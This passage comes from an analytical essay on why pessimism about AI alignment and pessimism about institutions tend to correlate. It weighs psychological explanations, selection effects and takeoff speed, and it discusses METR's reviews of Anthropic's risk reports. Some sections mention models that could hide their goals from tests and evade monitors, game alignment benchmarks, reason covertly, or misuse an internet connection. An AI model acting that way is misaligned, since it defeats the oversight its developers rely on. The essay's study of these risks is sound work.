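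| Aschenbrenner | A large, late response from scientists and society | The current research effort | Noticing the danger |
| Belrose and Pope | Developers who can test and retrain their systems | Regulators and any global authority | Making good rules, and correcting bad ones |

MIRI and Belrose disagree most about whether developers will be able to correct their mistakes. Belrose expects developers to make many small mistakes and learn from them, and opposes a pause partly because it would interrupt that learning. MIRI expects the first serious mistake with a superintelligence to be the last, so even a company that is excellent at fixing its mistakes wouldn't be competent enough to build one safely.

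Belrose fears that governments will restrict AI too much, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition will stop anyone from restricting it enough. A survey that asked only whether people trust institutions to handle AI might count both Belrose and Kulveit as pessimists.

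## Could temperament, politics or selection explain the link?

MIRI, Belrose and Pope all give arguments for their views, but people also form beliefs for reasons they don't mention and may not notice. Someone who distrusts authority or feels uneasy about AI could become pessimistic about both alignment and institutions without any evidence that connects the two. Both beliefs could still be true in that case, but people's attitudes, rather than facts about AI, would explain why they often go together.

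### Trust in the people in charge

Some people may be more trusting than others. Hardly anyone can check whether an AI system is safe, so most people rely on whoever is responsible for it. If they distrust AI companies and regulators, they will expect those organizations to do badly and may also think the technology is more dangerous.

This seems to happen with other hazards. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, their trust in the authorities managing each one, and their own knowledge of it. Trust was strongly correlated with perceived risk for hazards that people knew little about, but there was no significant correlation for hazards they knew well.

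The study can't show which belief came first. People might distrust the owners of a chemical plant because they already think the plant is dangerous. Relying on trust can also be sensible. If the only evidence that a model is safe comes from the company selling it, someone who has caught the company misleading people should give that evidence less weight.

If trust explains the link in AI, the two beliefs should be less correlated among people who know more about the subject. The superforecasters allow a rough check, because ten of the 20 who answered both questions counted as AI experts. The correlation (r) between alignment difficulty and disempowerment is about 0.29 for the non-experts and about −0.04 for the experts. The difference is in the predicted direction, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about half the time.

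But Carlsmith's reviewers probably knew more about AI risk than most of the superforecasters, and their answers were much more closely linked. A defender of the trust explanation could reply that nobody has experience with superintelligence, so even specialists have to rely on trust. That may be true, but it makes the explanation hard to test by comparing experts with everyone else.

A better test would measure trust directly, by asking people how much they trust courts, banks and hospitals before asking them about AI. If the link were just as strong among people with equal levels of trust, general trust wouldn't be the cause.

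### Feelings about a technology

People may also rely on their overall feeling about a technology when they answer specific questions about it. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic. Someone who dreads AI might give gloomy answers about both alignment and governments without considering the two questions separately.

The best-known evidence comes from two experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000). In one, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and surfing. Some had about five seconds for each rating and the others had no time limit. The time pressure was meant to make students rely more on their feelings.

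Students who thought something was more beneficial tended to think it was less risky, especially when they were rushed. The correlation across people averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure but close to zero without it.

The other experiment tried to change people's feelings. More than 200 American students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risks fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage had told them nothing about its benefits. Students who read that a technology was very useful also tended to think it was safer.

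Only about half of the passages shifted the rating they were meant to shift. When they did, the other rating moved in the expected direction 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the US and Britain. The table shows the average change in the rating that the passage didn't cover.

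| What people read | Rating it didn't cover | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |

Three of the four results match the original theory, but people who learned that a technology wasn't very useful didn't come to think it was riskier. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither they nor the original researchers showed that feelings caused the changes. People might have reasoned, for instance, that governments wouldn't allow a dangerous technology unless it was useful.

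These experiments are weak evidence about opinions on AI. Risk and benefit are properties of the same technology, but alignment difficulty and institutional competence are properties of different things, so a feeling about AI would also have to affect someone's opinion of Congress. The effect was also weak across people who had time to think, and Carlsmith's reviewers gave their probabilities after reading a long and careful report. A correlation of −0.12 gives little reason to expect the same effect to produce one of 0.81, or even 0.68.

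If general gloom explained the link, AI pessimists should also expect bad news on most related questions. But the concerned participants in the study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues mostly expected more government action than the skeptics did. When political news made three of them less worried, none mentioned that alignment also looked easier, as they might have if they had been relying on a general feeling.

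A broader version of this idea is that some people are pessimistic by temperament. One commenter on Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) suspected, without offering data, that poor mental health had led many people in AI safety to imagine the worst. But a gloomy temperament should also make people pessimistic about subjects unrelated to AI. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, but the gap was especially large for AI, which temperament alone wouldn't explain.

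An experiment could test the role of feelings more directly. Researchers could show people a realistic report of a breakthrough in alignment that doesn't mention governments or companies, and then ask how well institutions would handle a hard version of the problem. If the report made alignment look easier but didn't change people's opinion of institutions, then feelings probably don't explain much of the link.

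### Dislike of the remedy

People may also deny that a problem exists because they dislike the usual solution. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this with climate change. Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then read about a policy response. For some, the response was government regulation, such as a carbon tax. For others, it was a free-market approach, such as green technology. They then said how much warming they expected.

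Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22% of Republicans who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise by at least as much as the statement had said, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats' answers did not depend on which policy they read about.

The effect also appeared among liberals when the unwelcome solution was looser gun laws. Those who favored gun control were then more likely to play down how often violent burglars break into homes.

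In the case of AI, solution aversion would mostly work against the link between the two kinds of pessimism. The best-known remedies for a hard alignment problem involve governments licensing developers, restricting chips or stopping training runs. Someone who distrusts governments therefore has a motive to believe that alignment is easy and these remedies are unnecessary.

The effect could be fairly large if the climate figures carried over to AI alignment. Suppose 22 of 100 people who distrust governments think alignment is hard, compared with 55 of 100 who trust governments. The correlation between distrust of governments and technical pessimism would then be about −0.34.

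Belrose and Pope have roughly this combination of views. But both are AI researchers who give detailed technical arguments, and their views on alignment could also have shaped their views on regulation. If alignment is easy, strict regulation has less benefit, and its drawbacks are harder to justify.

Distrust of companies could have the opposite effect. People who dislike large technology companies might welcome evidence that alignment is hard, because it would strengthen the case for restraining those companies. They would then be pessimistic about both alignment and companies, but they might have a lot of faith in regulators. So if a survey asked about "institutions", pessimism about them could correlate positively with pessimism about alignment among people who think of OpenAI and negatively among people who think of Congress.

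The original effect may well be smaller than it looks. Each experiment that Duke Today describes had 120 to 188 participants, split between two parties and at least two versions of the text. If about 30 Republicans read each version of the climate text, the true gap could plausibly be from 10 to 56 percentage points.

Larger studies of climate opinions have found much smaller effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Six messages changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points. The effects differed little between the parties, although theories about targeted messages predict a difference. A 33-point gap within one party looks unusually large beside these results, though the comparison is loose because the studies didn't all measure the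 same thing.

People also don't always change their beliefs to suit their motives. In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) gave some Americans a chance to take $20 from a climate donation for themselves. About 41% took it. Everyone then guessed how many of 100 climate scientists doubted that humans were the main cause of global warming. People who had been able to take the money had a reason to exaggerate the doubt, but their average guess was 33, compared with 36 among people who hadn't been given the chance. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to what motivated reasoning would predict. The result doesn't refute Campbell and Kay, because the motive was self-interest rather than dislike of a policy, but it suggests that motives influence beliefs less than people often assume.

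Researchers could easily run Campbell and Kay's experiment on AI. Half the participants would read that the remedy for misalignment is strict government licensing, and the other half that it is private research and insurance. If people who distrust governments gave the same answers about alignment in both halves, solution aversion wouldn't be affecting them much. If it does affect them, it would be weakening the correlation between the two beliefs, so the evidence-based connection may be stronger than the raw correlation suggests.

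### Libertarian views of government

Much of the early worry about AI came from rationalists, a community interested in clear thinking with many members in the San Francisco Bay Area. A commenter on Barnett's post, JWS, described them as techno-optimistic libertarians whose ideology led them to expect governments to be ineffective, but admitted that this was an "overly broad stereotype".

Barnett replied that he broadly shared this background but drew a different conclusion from it. He expected governments to regulate any scary new technology by default, though not always thoughtfully. He quoted an old joke in which officials respond to a crisis by adopting whatever measure is at hand, because they feel they must do something.

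Libertarians have long complained about overregulation, so Barnett's expectation fits their views at least as well as the one JWS described. Someone who thinks officials banned useful medicines and held back nuclear power has little reason to expect them to leave AI unregulated. Distrust of government can lead people to expect too little regulation, too much, or the wrong kind, and these expectations have very different implications for AI risk.

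Libertarian politics also explains only one of the two beliefs, since it gives people a reason to doubt governments but no obvious reason to think alignment is hard. If anything, libertarians who are techno-optimists would expect engineers to solve alignment.

If nearly all rationalists were libertarians, their politics couldn't explain why some of them are more pessimistic than others. Libertarianism could only help explain differences between rationalists and everyone else.

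Differences between communities can still create a correlation. Suppose 80% of one community think alignment is hard and 80% distrust institutions, while both figures are 20% in another. Within each community the two beliefs are unrelated. These are the numbers for 100 people from each:

| Views | First community | Second community | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic about both | 64 | 4 | 68 |
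| Pessimistic about alignment only | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Pessimistic about institutions only | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Optimistic about both | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| **Correlation** | **0** | **0** | **0.36** |

Someone who surveyed all 200 people without asking about their community would find a moderate link. Communities could come to differ like this by chance, because people pick up opinions from their friends and colleagues.

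Another explanation JWS gave was a habit of avoiding politics, which JWS traced to Yudkowsky's essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. Lukas Finnveden objected that Yudkowsky calls politics an important subject for individual thinkers and mainly warns against using it to learn or discuss rationality. JWS answered that readers had stretched the advice into a general rule. People who followed such a rule might know a lot about machine learning and very little about how a bill becomes law. That could make them underestimate governments, but it doesn't explain why they would think alignment is hard.

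JWS also mentioned that many people expected a very fast takeoff, in which case what governments did wouldn't matter much. This competes with the political explanation because it rests on a claim about AI. In a follow-up, JWS suggested that opinions about regulation may come from opinions about alignment and timing. Clumsy regulation doesn't make things much worse if powerful AI is close and alignment is hard, but it may be one of the main dangers if AI is further off and alignment is fairly easy.

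Another commenter, SammyDMartin, thought pessimists had misread what governments did before 2023. To someone who already found the danger of AI obvious in 2021, official inaction suggested that governments couldn't deal with it. But officials may not have understood the evidence yet. The link could arise this way even if political views played no part. When a government ignores AI, a technical pessimist concludes that it is incompetent, while a technical optimist concludes that its priorities are sensible.

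If that were the main cause, pessimists should have become more hopeful about institutions once politicians began to take the risk seriously. MIRI became only slightly more hopeful. Pessimists may also have had good reason to count institutions' slowness to understand the risk as a failure, since noticing a danger is part of being competent.

The political explanation would fail if the link were just as strong among people who share the same politics, but none of the commenters offered figures on rationalists' political views. Some of the most pessimistic people, at MIRI, now propose a treaty, and few policies are less libertarian. This doesn't fit the stereotype of rationalists as libertarians, though MIRI's staff may have adopted the proposal in spite of their politics because they saw no better option.

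### Who speaks in public

The beliefs could also be unrelated in the population and still look linked among the people whose opinions we hear. People who are pessimistic about both alignment and institutions, or optimistic about both, may be more likely to speak publicly because their message is simpler. "The problem is hard and nobody will handle it" and "The problem is easy and we're handling it" both make good headlines. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard but expects governments to cope has less reason to write either an alarming article or a reassuring one.

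If 80% of people with matching views speak but only 30% of those with mixed views do, the correlation among the speakers is about 0.45. If instead everyone who is pessimistic about at least one of the two subjects speaks and nobody else does, the correlation is −0.5.

| Views | Population | Matching views speak more | Only pessimists speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic about both | 100 | 80 | 100 |
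| Pessimistic about alignment only | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Pessimistic about institutions only | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Optimistic about both | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | **0** | **0.45** | **−0.5** |

People who aren't worried about anything have little reason to join AI safety conferences and forums, so a participant who is relaxed about alignment is probably worried about institutions. This selection effect, which statisticians call Berkson's paradox, could easily produce a negative correlation between the two worries among participants.

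Both kinds of selection probably happen at once. Suppose the two beliefs are unrelated in the whole population, but 80% of people who are pessimistic about both speak out, compared with 30% of those with mixed views. The beliefs will still be positively correlated among people who speak out, as long as more than about 11% of those who are optimistic about both do so.

Much of the correlation among Carlsmith's ten reviewers depends on three optimists. Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Thorstad were the only reviewers who gave less than 50% for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Without them, the correlation falls from about 0.81 to about 0.40.

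Selection would have to be quite strong to produce the reviewers' correlation on its own. In the simple model, people with matching views would have to be about five times as likely to take part as people with mixed views to produce a correlation of 0.68, the figure without Thorstad. It isn't obvious why the choice of reviewers for a long philosophical report would favor matching views that heavily. But weaker selection combined with chance might be enough, because ten people can easily show a higher correlation than the group they come from.

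Selection is known to have happened in one study, where Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues deliberately recruited people from the two extremes. Good Judgment didn't choose its superforecasters that way, and the link among them was weak. The selection explanation predicts this, but so does the feeling-based explanation if good forecasters are better at setting their feelings aside, so the result doesn't favor either one.

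To separate these explanations, researchers would need to include people who don't usually speak publicly about AI risk. They could draw a random sample of machine-learning researchers, pay them enough that most reply, and ask separately about alignment, companies and governments. They could then compare respondents who have spoken publicly about AI risk with those who haven't. If the link were equally strong in both groups, differences in who chooses to speak publicly wouldn't explain it.

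Researchers could also test these explanations by trying to change people's minds. Trust and feelings are supposed to connect the two beliefs within one person, but selection only changes whose beliefs we hear. If selection were the whole explanation, convincing a pessimistic speaker that alignment is easy would not change their opinion of governments and companies.

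## When does shared evidence justify holding both beliefs?

A careful person could reach both kinds of pessimism from a single fact about AI that makes alignment harder and institutions less effective. Takeoff speed is the most obvious candidate, because a fast takeoff gives researchers less time to fix faults and governments less time to act. Feelings, politics and selection could also make the two kinds of pessimism go together without good evidence for either.

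### Takeoff speed as a common cause

Statisticians call a fact like this a common cause. Imagine someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of a fast takeoff and gives these invented probabilities:

| Claim | If takeoff is fast | If takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 80% | 40% |
| Institutions fail | 80% | 40% |

Here, "institutions fail" means that governments and companies take fewer precautions than a hard problem would need. Takeoff speed is the only connection between this claim and the claim that alignment is hard. Someone who already knew how fast takeoff would be would therefore learn nothing more about institutions by finding out that alignment is hard.

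They start with a credence of 60% in each claim, then learn that alignment is hard. Hard alignment is twice as likely if takeoff is fast, so their credence in a fast takeoff rises from 50% to 67%. Their credence in institutional failure rises from 60% to 67% (two thirds of 80% plus one third of 40%), so even proof that alignment is hard makes them only slightly more pessimistic about institutions.

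Now take three people who agree with every number in the table and disagree only about takeoff speed:

| Credence in a fast takeoff | Alignment is hard | Institutions fail | Institutions fail, after learning that alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 44% | 47% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| 90% | 76% | 76% | 78% |

Across these people, the correlation between the two beliefs is 1. Yet none of them would change their credence in institutional failure by more than about seven percentage points after learning that alignment is hard. So two beliefs can be strongly correlated across people even if they depend only weakly on each other in any one person's mind. Real people would disagree about the 80% and 40% figures, which would make the correlation imperfect.

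Nobody in this example has reasoned badly, and each person's two beliefs are as well supported as their view of takeoff speed. They disagree about why takeoff would be fast or slow. In his exchange with Soares, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith asked how Soares's pessimism would change if takeoff were slower, or if one AI system would find it harder to overpower everyone else. He expected questions like these to be an important source of their disagreement.

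Soares thought AI abilities would probably arrive in jumps, because an AI that gets 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine doesn't have a machine that is 90% as powerful. Carlsmith replied that there is also a sharp difference between flying and not flying, but the first planes in 1903 flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time to build one that could cross the Atlantic. Another possible route to a fast takeoff is that AI speeds up AI research before reaching human level, but Soares's view didn't depend much on this. Evidence against one route might not change the mind of someone who expects the other.

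None of Carlsmith's six premises is about takeoff speed, so the answers from his reviewers and the superforecasters can't show how much of the link takeoff speed explains.

### Evidence about both beliefs, and about only one

If the common-cause explanation is right, people who differ only over takeoff speed should still agree about evidence unrelated to takeoff speed. Sorting the evidence by what it bears on helps to check this.

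| Evidence | What it suggests about alignment | What it suggests about institutions |
|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up AI research | Researchers have less time to study each generation of models | Governments have less time to act |
| A safety-minded company's models misbehave | Current training methods are unreliable | The company's checks may be poor |
| Governments didn't ban gain-of-function research soon after COVID-19 | Nothing | Governments can respond slowly to a disaster |
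| Researchers find a reliable way to read a model's goals | Alignment is easier than it looked | Very little |

Hubinger's opinion of existing models, for example, is evidence about alignment alone. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he imagined choosing between what Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, and a typical person would each want after ideal reflection. He thought it would be a close call and that he would probably pick Claude. That is a surprisingly favorable comparison from someone who was still very worried about future models, but it has almost no bearing on what Congress will do.

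The best recent evidence about takeoff speed comes from METR's study of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but thinks they may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. This makes a fast takeoff somewhat more plausible, which should slightly increase both kinds of pessimism.

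Outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. The reason is sensible, but the removal leaves the public less able to judge how close a fast takeoff is. Even people who had seen the evidence were unsure, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

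It is harder to tell which of the two beliefs the conduct of AI companies bears on. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an argument between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin listed nine things the company had done that seemed inconsistent with its warnings. One was spending heavily on using AI to accelerate research, which could make takeoff faster and so bears on both beliefs. Another was sharing a draft bill that would override parts of state AI laws, which is evidence about the company's politics but not about how hard alignment is.

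Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as supporting California's AI law and delaying a model. He accepted that the company could have handled three of Calvin's nine items better, including the draft bill. Readers could become more or less pessimistic about Anthropic depending on which list they find more important.

Mowshowitz thinks that choice depends partly on the technical problem. If it is difficult but within reach of Anthropic's approach, a well-run company that cares about safety might be enough. If it is much harder, the same company isn't good enough, because the problem requires more effort than the company supplies.

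### METR's review of misalignment at Anthropic

METR's October review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a good example of evidence about both beliefs, because the report makes claims about both. The report first makes two claims about the technology, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. It then argues that the company's monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if some kinds of misalignment were present, though it rates them as only "somewhat likely" to succeed against the worst kind.

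The safeguards are meant to help if the first set of claims is wrong, but both could fail for the same reason. A model clever enough to hide its goals during testing might also be able to hide its actions from the monitors. So if the tests have failed, there is more reason to worry about the monitoring.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in July. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to alignment training and the company's safeguards, so their agreement doesn't support optimism about either alignment or institutions. It will also become less reassuring as models become more capable.

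They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The finding about monitoring counts mostly against the company. The criticism of the report as a whole is more ambiguous, because Anthropic might have failed to rule out misalignment through carelessness or because nobody knows how to do it.

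A simple model shows what to conclude from ambiguous evidence like this. Before reading the review, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard and, separately, a 50% chance that the company is careless. These are their invented estimates of how likely the company is to produce an inadequate report:

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment hard** | 60% | 90% |
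| **Alignment easy** | 10% | 60% |

Learning that the report is inadequate justifies more pessimism about both alignment and the company, so they should raise their credence that alignment is hard and their credence that the company is careless from 50% to 68% each. If they then learn for certain that alignment is hard, their credence that the company is careless should fall from 68% to 60%, because the difficulty of alignment explains much of the report's inadequacy. If they instead learn that alignment is easy, that credence should rise to 86%, because a careful company would rarely produce an inadequate report on an easy problem.

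Among people with these estimates, those who had read the review would be more pessimistic about both alignment and the company than those who hadn't. The two beliefs would therefore go together across people, even though each reader should blame the company somewhat less after getting bad news about alignment.

Some accidents need two faults to happen, and finding one of them doesn't make the other less likely. The break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July required both a mistaken internet connection and models that would misuse it, and Anthropic blamed both its operational security and its models' alignment.

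The review also contains a little good news about institutions. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but let METR publish an unflattering assessment without redactions. However, Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal report. One such review of one company should change a reader's credences somewhat, but probably by less than the 18 percentage points in the example.

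### Could a harder problem produce a better response?

So far, bad news about alignment has mostly been bad news about institutions too, or at least about the company that produced it. But if alignment turns out to be visibly difficult, frightened governments and companies may try harder, which would be good news about institutions.

This seems to have happened to some extent in 2026. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after that summer's incidents. Some researchers and industry leaders also decided that the risk of losing control was urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes much the same reaction from a more skeptical position, and notes that warnings about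 existential risk were increasingly reaching the general public.

It is hard to tell how much of this was a reaction to misaligned models, because Cotra says AI progress also seemed to be accelerating, and people may have been responding just as much to that. Asking for a slower pace is also much easier than slowing down.

Even a moderate reaction could cancel the dependence in the takeoff example. Suppose that in a slow takeoff, people have time to see that alignment is hard and respond. The chance that institutions fail is then 20% if alignment is hard and about 53% if it is easy, because fewer alarming failures lead to fewer precautions. The average is still 40%. In a fast takeoff, nobody has time to react, so the chance stays at 80% either way.

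With these numbers, someone who gives a 50% chance of a fast takeoff and learns that alignment is hard should keep their credence in institutional failure at 60%. A fast takeoff now looks more likely, which raises the chance of failure, but the institutional response in a slow takeoff looks better, which lowers it by the same amount. Among people who differ only over takeoff speed, beliefs about alignment and institutions would still be perfectly correlated.

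A stronger reaction would make the dependence negative, but only if people can see the difficulty. Kapoor and Narayanan report that many people in AI safety expect alignment to get harder as AI agents learn to reason covertly. If so, the problem would become harder to see as it got worse. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to seize control, and that a model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to game the test.

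Better institutions can also make alignment look harder, because they find more faults. A blog post on the same report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters and raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A company that never checked its filters would have reported fewer problems. People who judge alignment by the number of reported problems could therefore become more pessimistic about it just as companies get better at finding them.

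### Joshi's argument against convenient bundles of belief

In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, writing about American politics, argued that people should be suspicious of some combinations of their own beliefs. For example, someone's opinion of the minimum wage doesn't commit them to any opinion of how police treat African Americans. Yet in a survey of 406 people, support for a higher minimum wage had a correlation of 0.44 with the belief that police target African Americans unfairly.

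Joshi lists nine disputes like these. A person who confidently takes their side's position on all nine must believe that the other side is wrong about all nine. Ignorance wouldn't explain that, because people who know no physics and guess on a quiz with two options per question get about half the answers right, and their answers don't cluster. For a group to be wrong about nearly everything, something must steer it toward the false answer across unrelated subjects.

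Joshi finds it hard to think of anything realistic that would do this. He thinks it more likely that neither side is right about everything, and that people on both sides hold many of their views for reasons unrelated to their truth. Confident partisans should therefore become less confident, or look for good evidence from the other side.

Joshi considers several replies. One is that the other side may be less intelligent, but the research he cites doesn't show a clear difference, and low intelligence should produce random mistakes anyway. Another is that one side may have moral instincts, such as loyalty or respect for authority, that mislead it on many issues. He takes this reply more seriously, but anyone who uses it has to show that those instincts are misleading.

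A third reply is that sensitivity to threats isn't necessarily a bias. Some psychologists think conservatives pay more attention to bad things than liberals do, which could affect their views on many subjects. But this would be a mistake only if the world is safer than conservatives think. Similarly, general cautiousness might make someone pessimistic about both alignment and institutions, but we can't call that a bias without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

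Joshi's argument doesn't apply when one mistake explains all the others. He imagines an engineer who thinks gravity on the Moon is 2.62 meters per second squared when it is really 1.62. That one error explains why she gets one calculation after another wrong. He accepts that if a single principle lies behind all of one side's views, those views raise only the usual problems about disagreement.

Beliefs about alignment and institutions look much more like the engineer's calculations than like Joshi's nine disputes, because a person who is wrong about takeoff speed will tend to be wrong about both. There are also only two beliefs, so even if they were unrelated, someone guessing between two options on each would get both wrong a quarter of the time, compared with about 0.2% for getting all nine wrong. Joshi's argument therefore gives little reason to distrust someone just for being pessimistic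 about both.

Camp membership is a more plausible explanation when people share a larger set of beliefs. Many people who are pessimistic about alignment and institutions also have firm views on whether companies should release open models, what the pandemic showed about governments, and whether a long pause would lead to tyranny. Takeoff speed can't explain all of these. If people divide over gain-of-function policy the same way they divide over alignment, then camp membership probably explains some of their opinions. The few cases in this debate are mixed. Soares and Aschenbrenner were both worried about AI but drew opposite lessons from the pandemic, which is mildly reassuring.

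The argument applies equally to optimists. Someone who thinks alignment is easy, regulators are clumsy, open models are safe and AI will make everyone rich also has a convenient set of beliefs. But people with mixed views aren't necessarily more rational. Joshi points out that someone who formed political opinions by reading tea leaves would probably end up with a mixture.

### The chance that both claims are true

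The worst future in this debate requires both a hard alignment problem and inadequate institutions. If these conditions depend on each other, multiplying their individual probabilities gives the wrong probability that both hold.

Let p be someone's credence that alignment is hard and q their credence that institutions fail. The chance that both are true is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Here r measures dependence within that one person's beliefs. The formula comes from scoring each claim 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both claims are true, minus pq. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)), gives r, and rearranging gives the formula.

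These are the results when both credences are 50%:

| r | Both true | Only one true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.17 | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Positive dependence between the two claims raises the probability of the worst combination, where both are true, and the best, where both are false, by the same amount. Someone who learns that the claims are closely connected should worry less about mixed futures, such as a reckless government controlling obedient AI, and more about both problems occurring together.

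In the original takeoff example, r is only about 0.17 for someone who gives a 50% chance of a fast takeoff. For r to reach 0.6 with credences of 50%, the common cause would have to affect both claims much more strongly, making each about 89% likely in a fast takeoff and 11% likely in a slow one. Few people are that sure of what takeoff speed would imply for either claim.

The correlation of about 0.81 among Carlsmith's reviewers should not be used as r, because it compares different people's answers. Putting it into the formula would raise the chance that both claims are true from 25% to 45%, even if no reviewer thought the claims had much to do with each other. To find the right r, a survey would have to ask people how likely institutions are to fail if alignment is hard, and how likely they are to fail if it is easy.

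### The multiple-stage fallacy

Treating related claims as independent causes larger errors as the number of claims grows. For example, six claims might each have an 80% chance of being true in a fast takeoff and a 40% chance in a slow one. If the two speeds are equally likely, each claim has a 60% chance overall. Multiplying the six overall chances gives 4.7%, but if the claims are related only through takeoff speed, the chance that all six are true is 13.3%, almost three times as high.

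Critics call this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone divides a disaster into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities, and gets a reassuringly small number. Besides ignoring how the steps depend on each other, they may be reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 98%. They may also forget that the disaster can happen without following all the steps.

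Carlsmith's premises avoid the first problem in principle, because people are asked to estimate the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. If they do this, multiplying the probabilities is correct however strongly the premises depend on each other.

For a version of the argument with three premises, Soares gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspected this was too low, partly because he had probably not corrected for the fallacy himself and partly because he could imagine catastrophes that didn't quite fit the premises. Carlsmith's figure for the same version was about 5%. Correcting for the fallacy couldn't plausibly close a gap that large, so most of it must be real disagreement.

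The superforecasters' answers show a smaller discrepancy. Their median probability that all six premises would come true was 1%, but multiplying their medians for the individual premises gives about 0.2%. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports that the survey included a warning about the fallacy and a question about whether the product of their answers differed from the probability they would have given directly.

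That fivefold gap isn't proof that anyone reasoned badly, because medians don't multiply neatly. Here are three imaginary forecasters who all multiply correctly:

| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| C | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| **Median** | **20%** | **20%** | **18%** |

Multiplying the two medians gives 4%, but the median answer for both premises together is 18%. This effect of multiplying medians can't explain why two superforecasters gave overall estimates far higher than the product of their own six probabilities. They may have committed the fallacy, or they may have included disasters that Carlsmith's premises leave out.

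A differently worded question implied a still higher figure, about 2.4%. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Some of the increase comes from the extra 130 years and the different definitions. All three of the superforecasters' figures are still far below Soares's 77%.

The fallacy can also make people too pessimistic. A long list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive will produce a low estimated probability of survival, as in Soares's example of three requirements for solving alignment.

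### Experts who share one assumption

If a respected researcher is pessimistic about both alignment and governments because of their view of takeoff speed, the two opinions amount to one warning, though a non-expert might count them as two. In the takeoff example, anyone who hears that a person is 76% confident that alignment is hard can work out that the person is also 76% confident that institutions will fail, so they learn nothing more from hearing the second number.

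Adding experts helps less if they share an assumption. If the errors of any two of n experts have correlation c, averaging all n opinions is about as useful as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are about as useful as 1.8 independent ones. The formula also applies to optimists, such as those who have all read the same essay on why takeoff will be slow.

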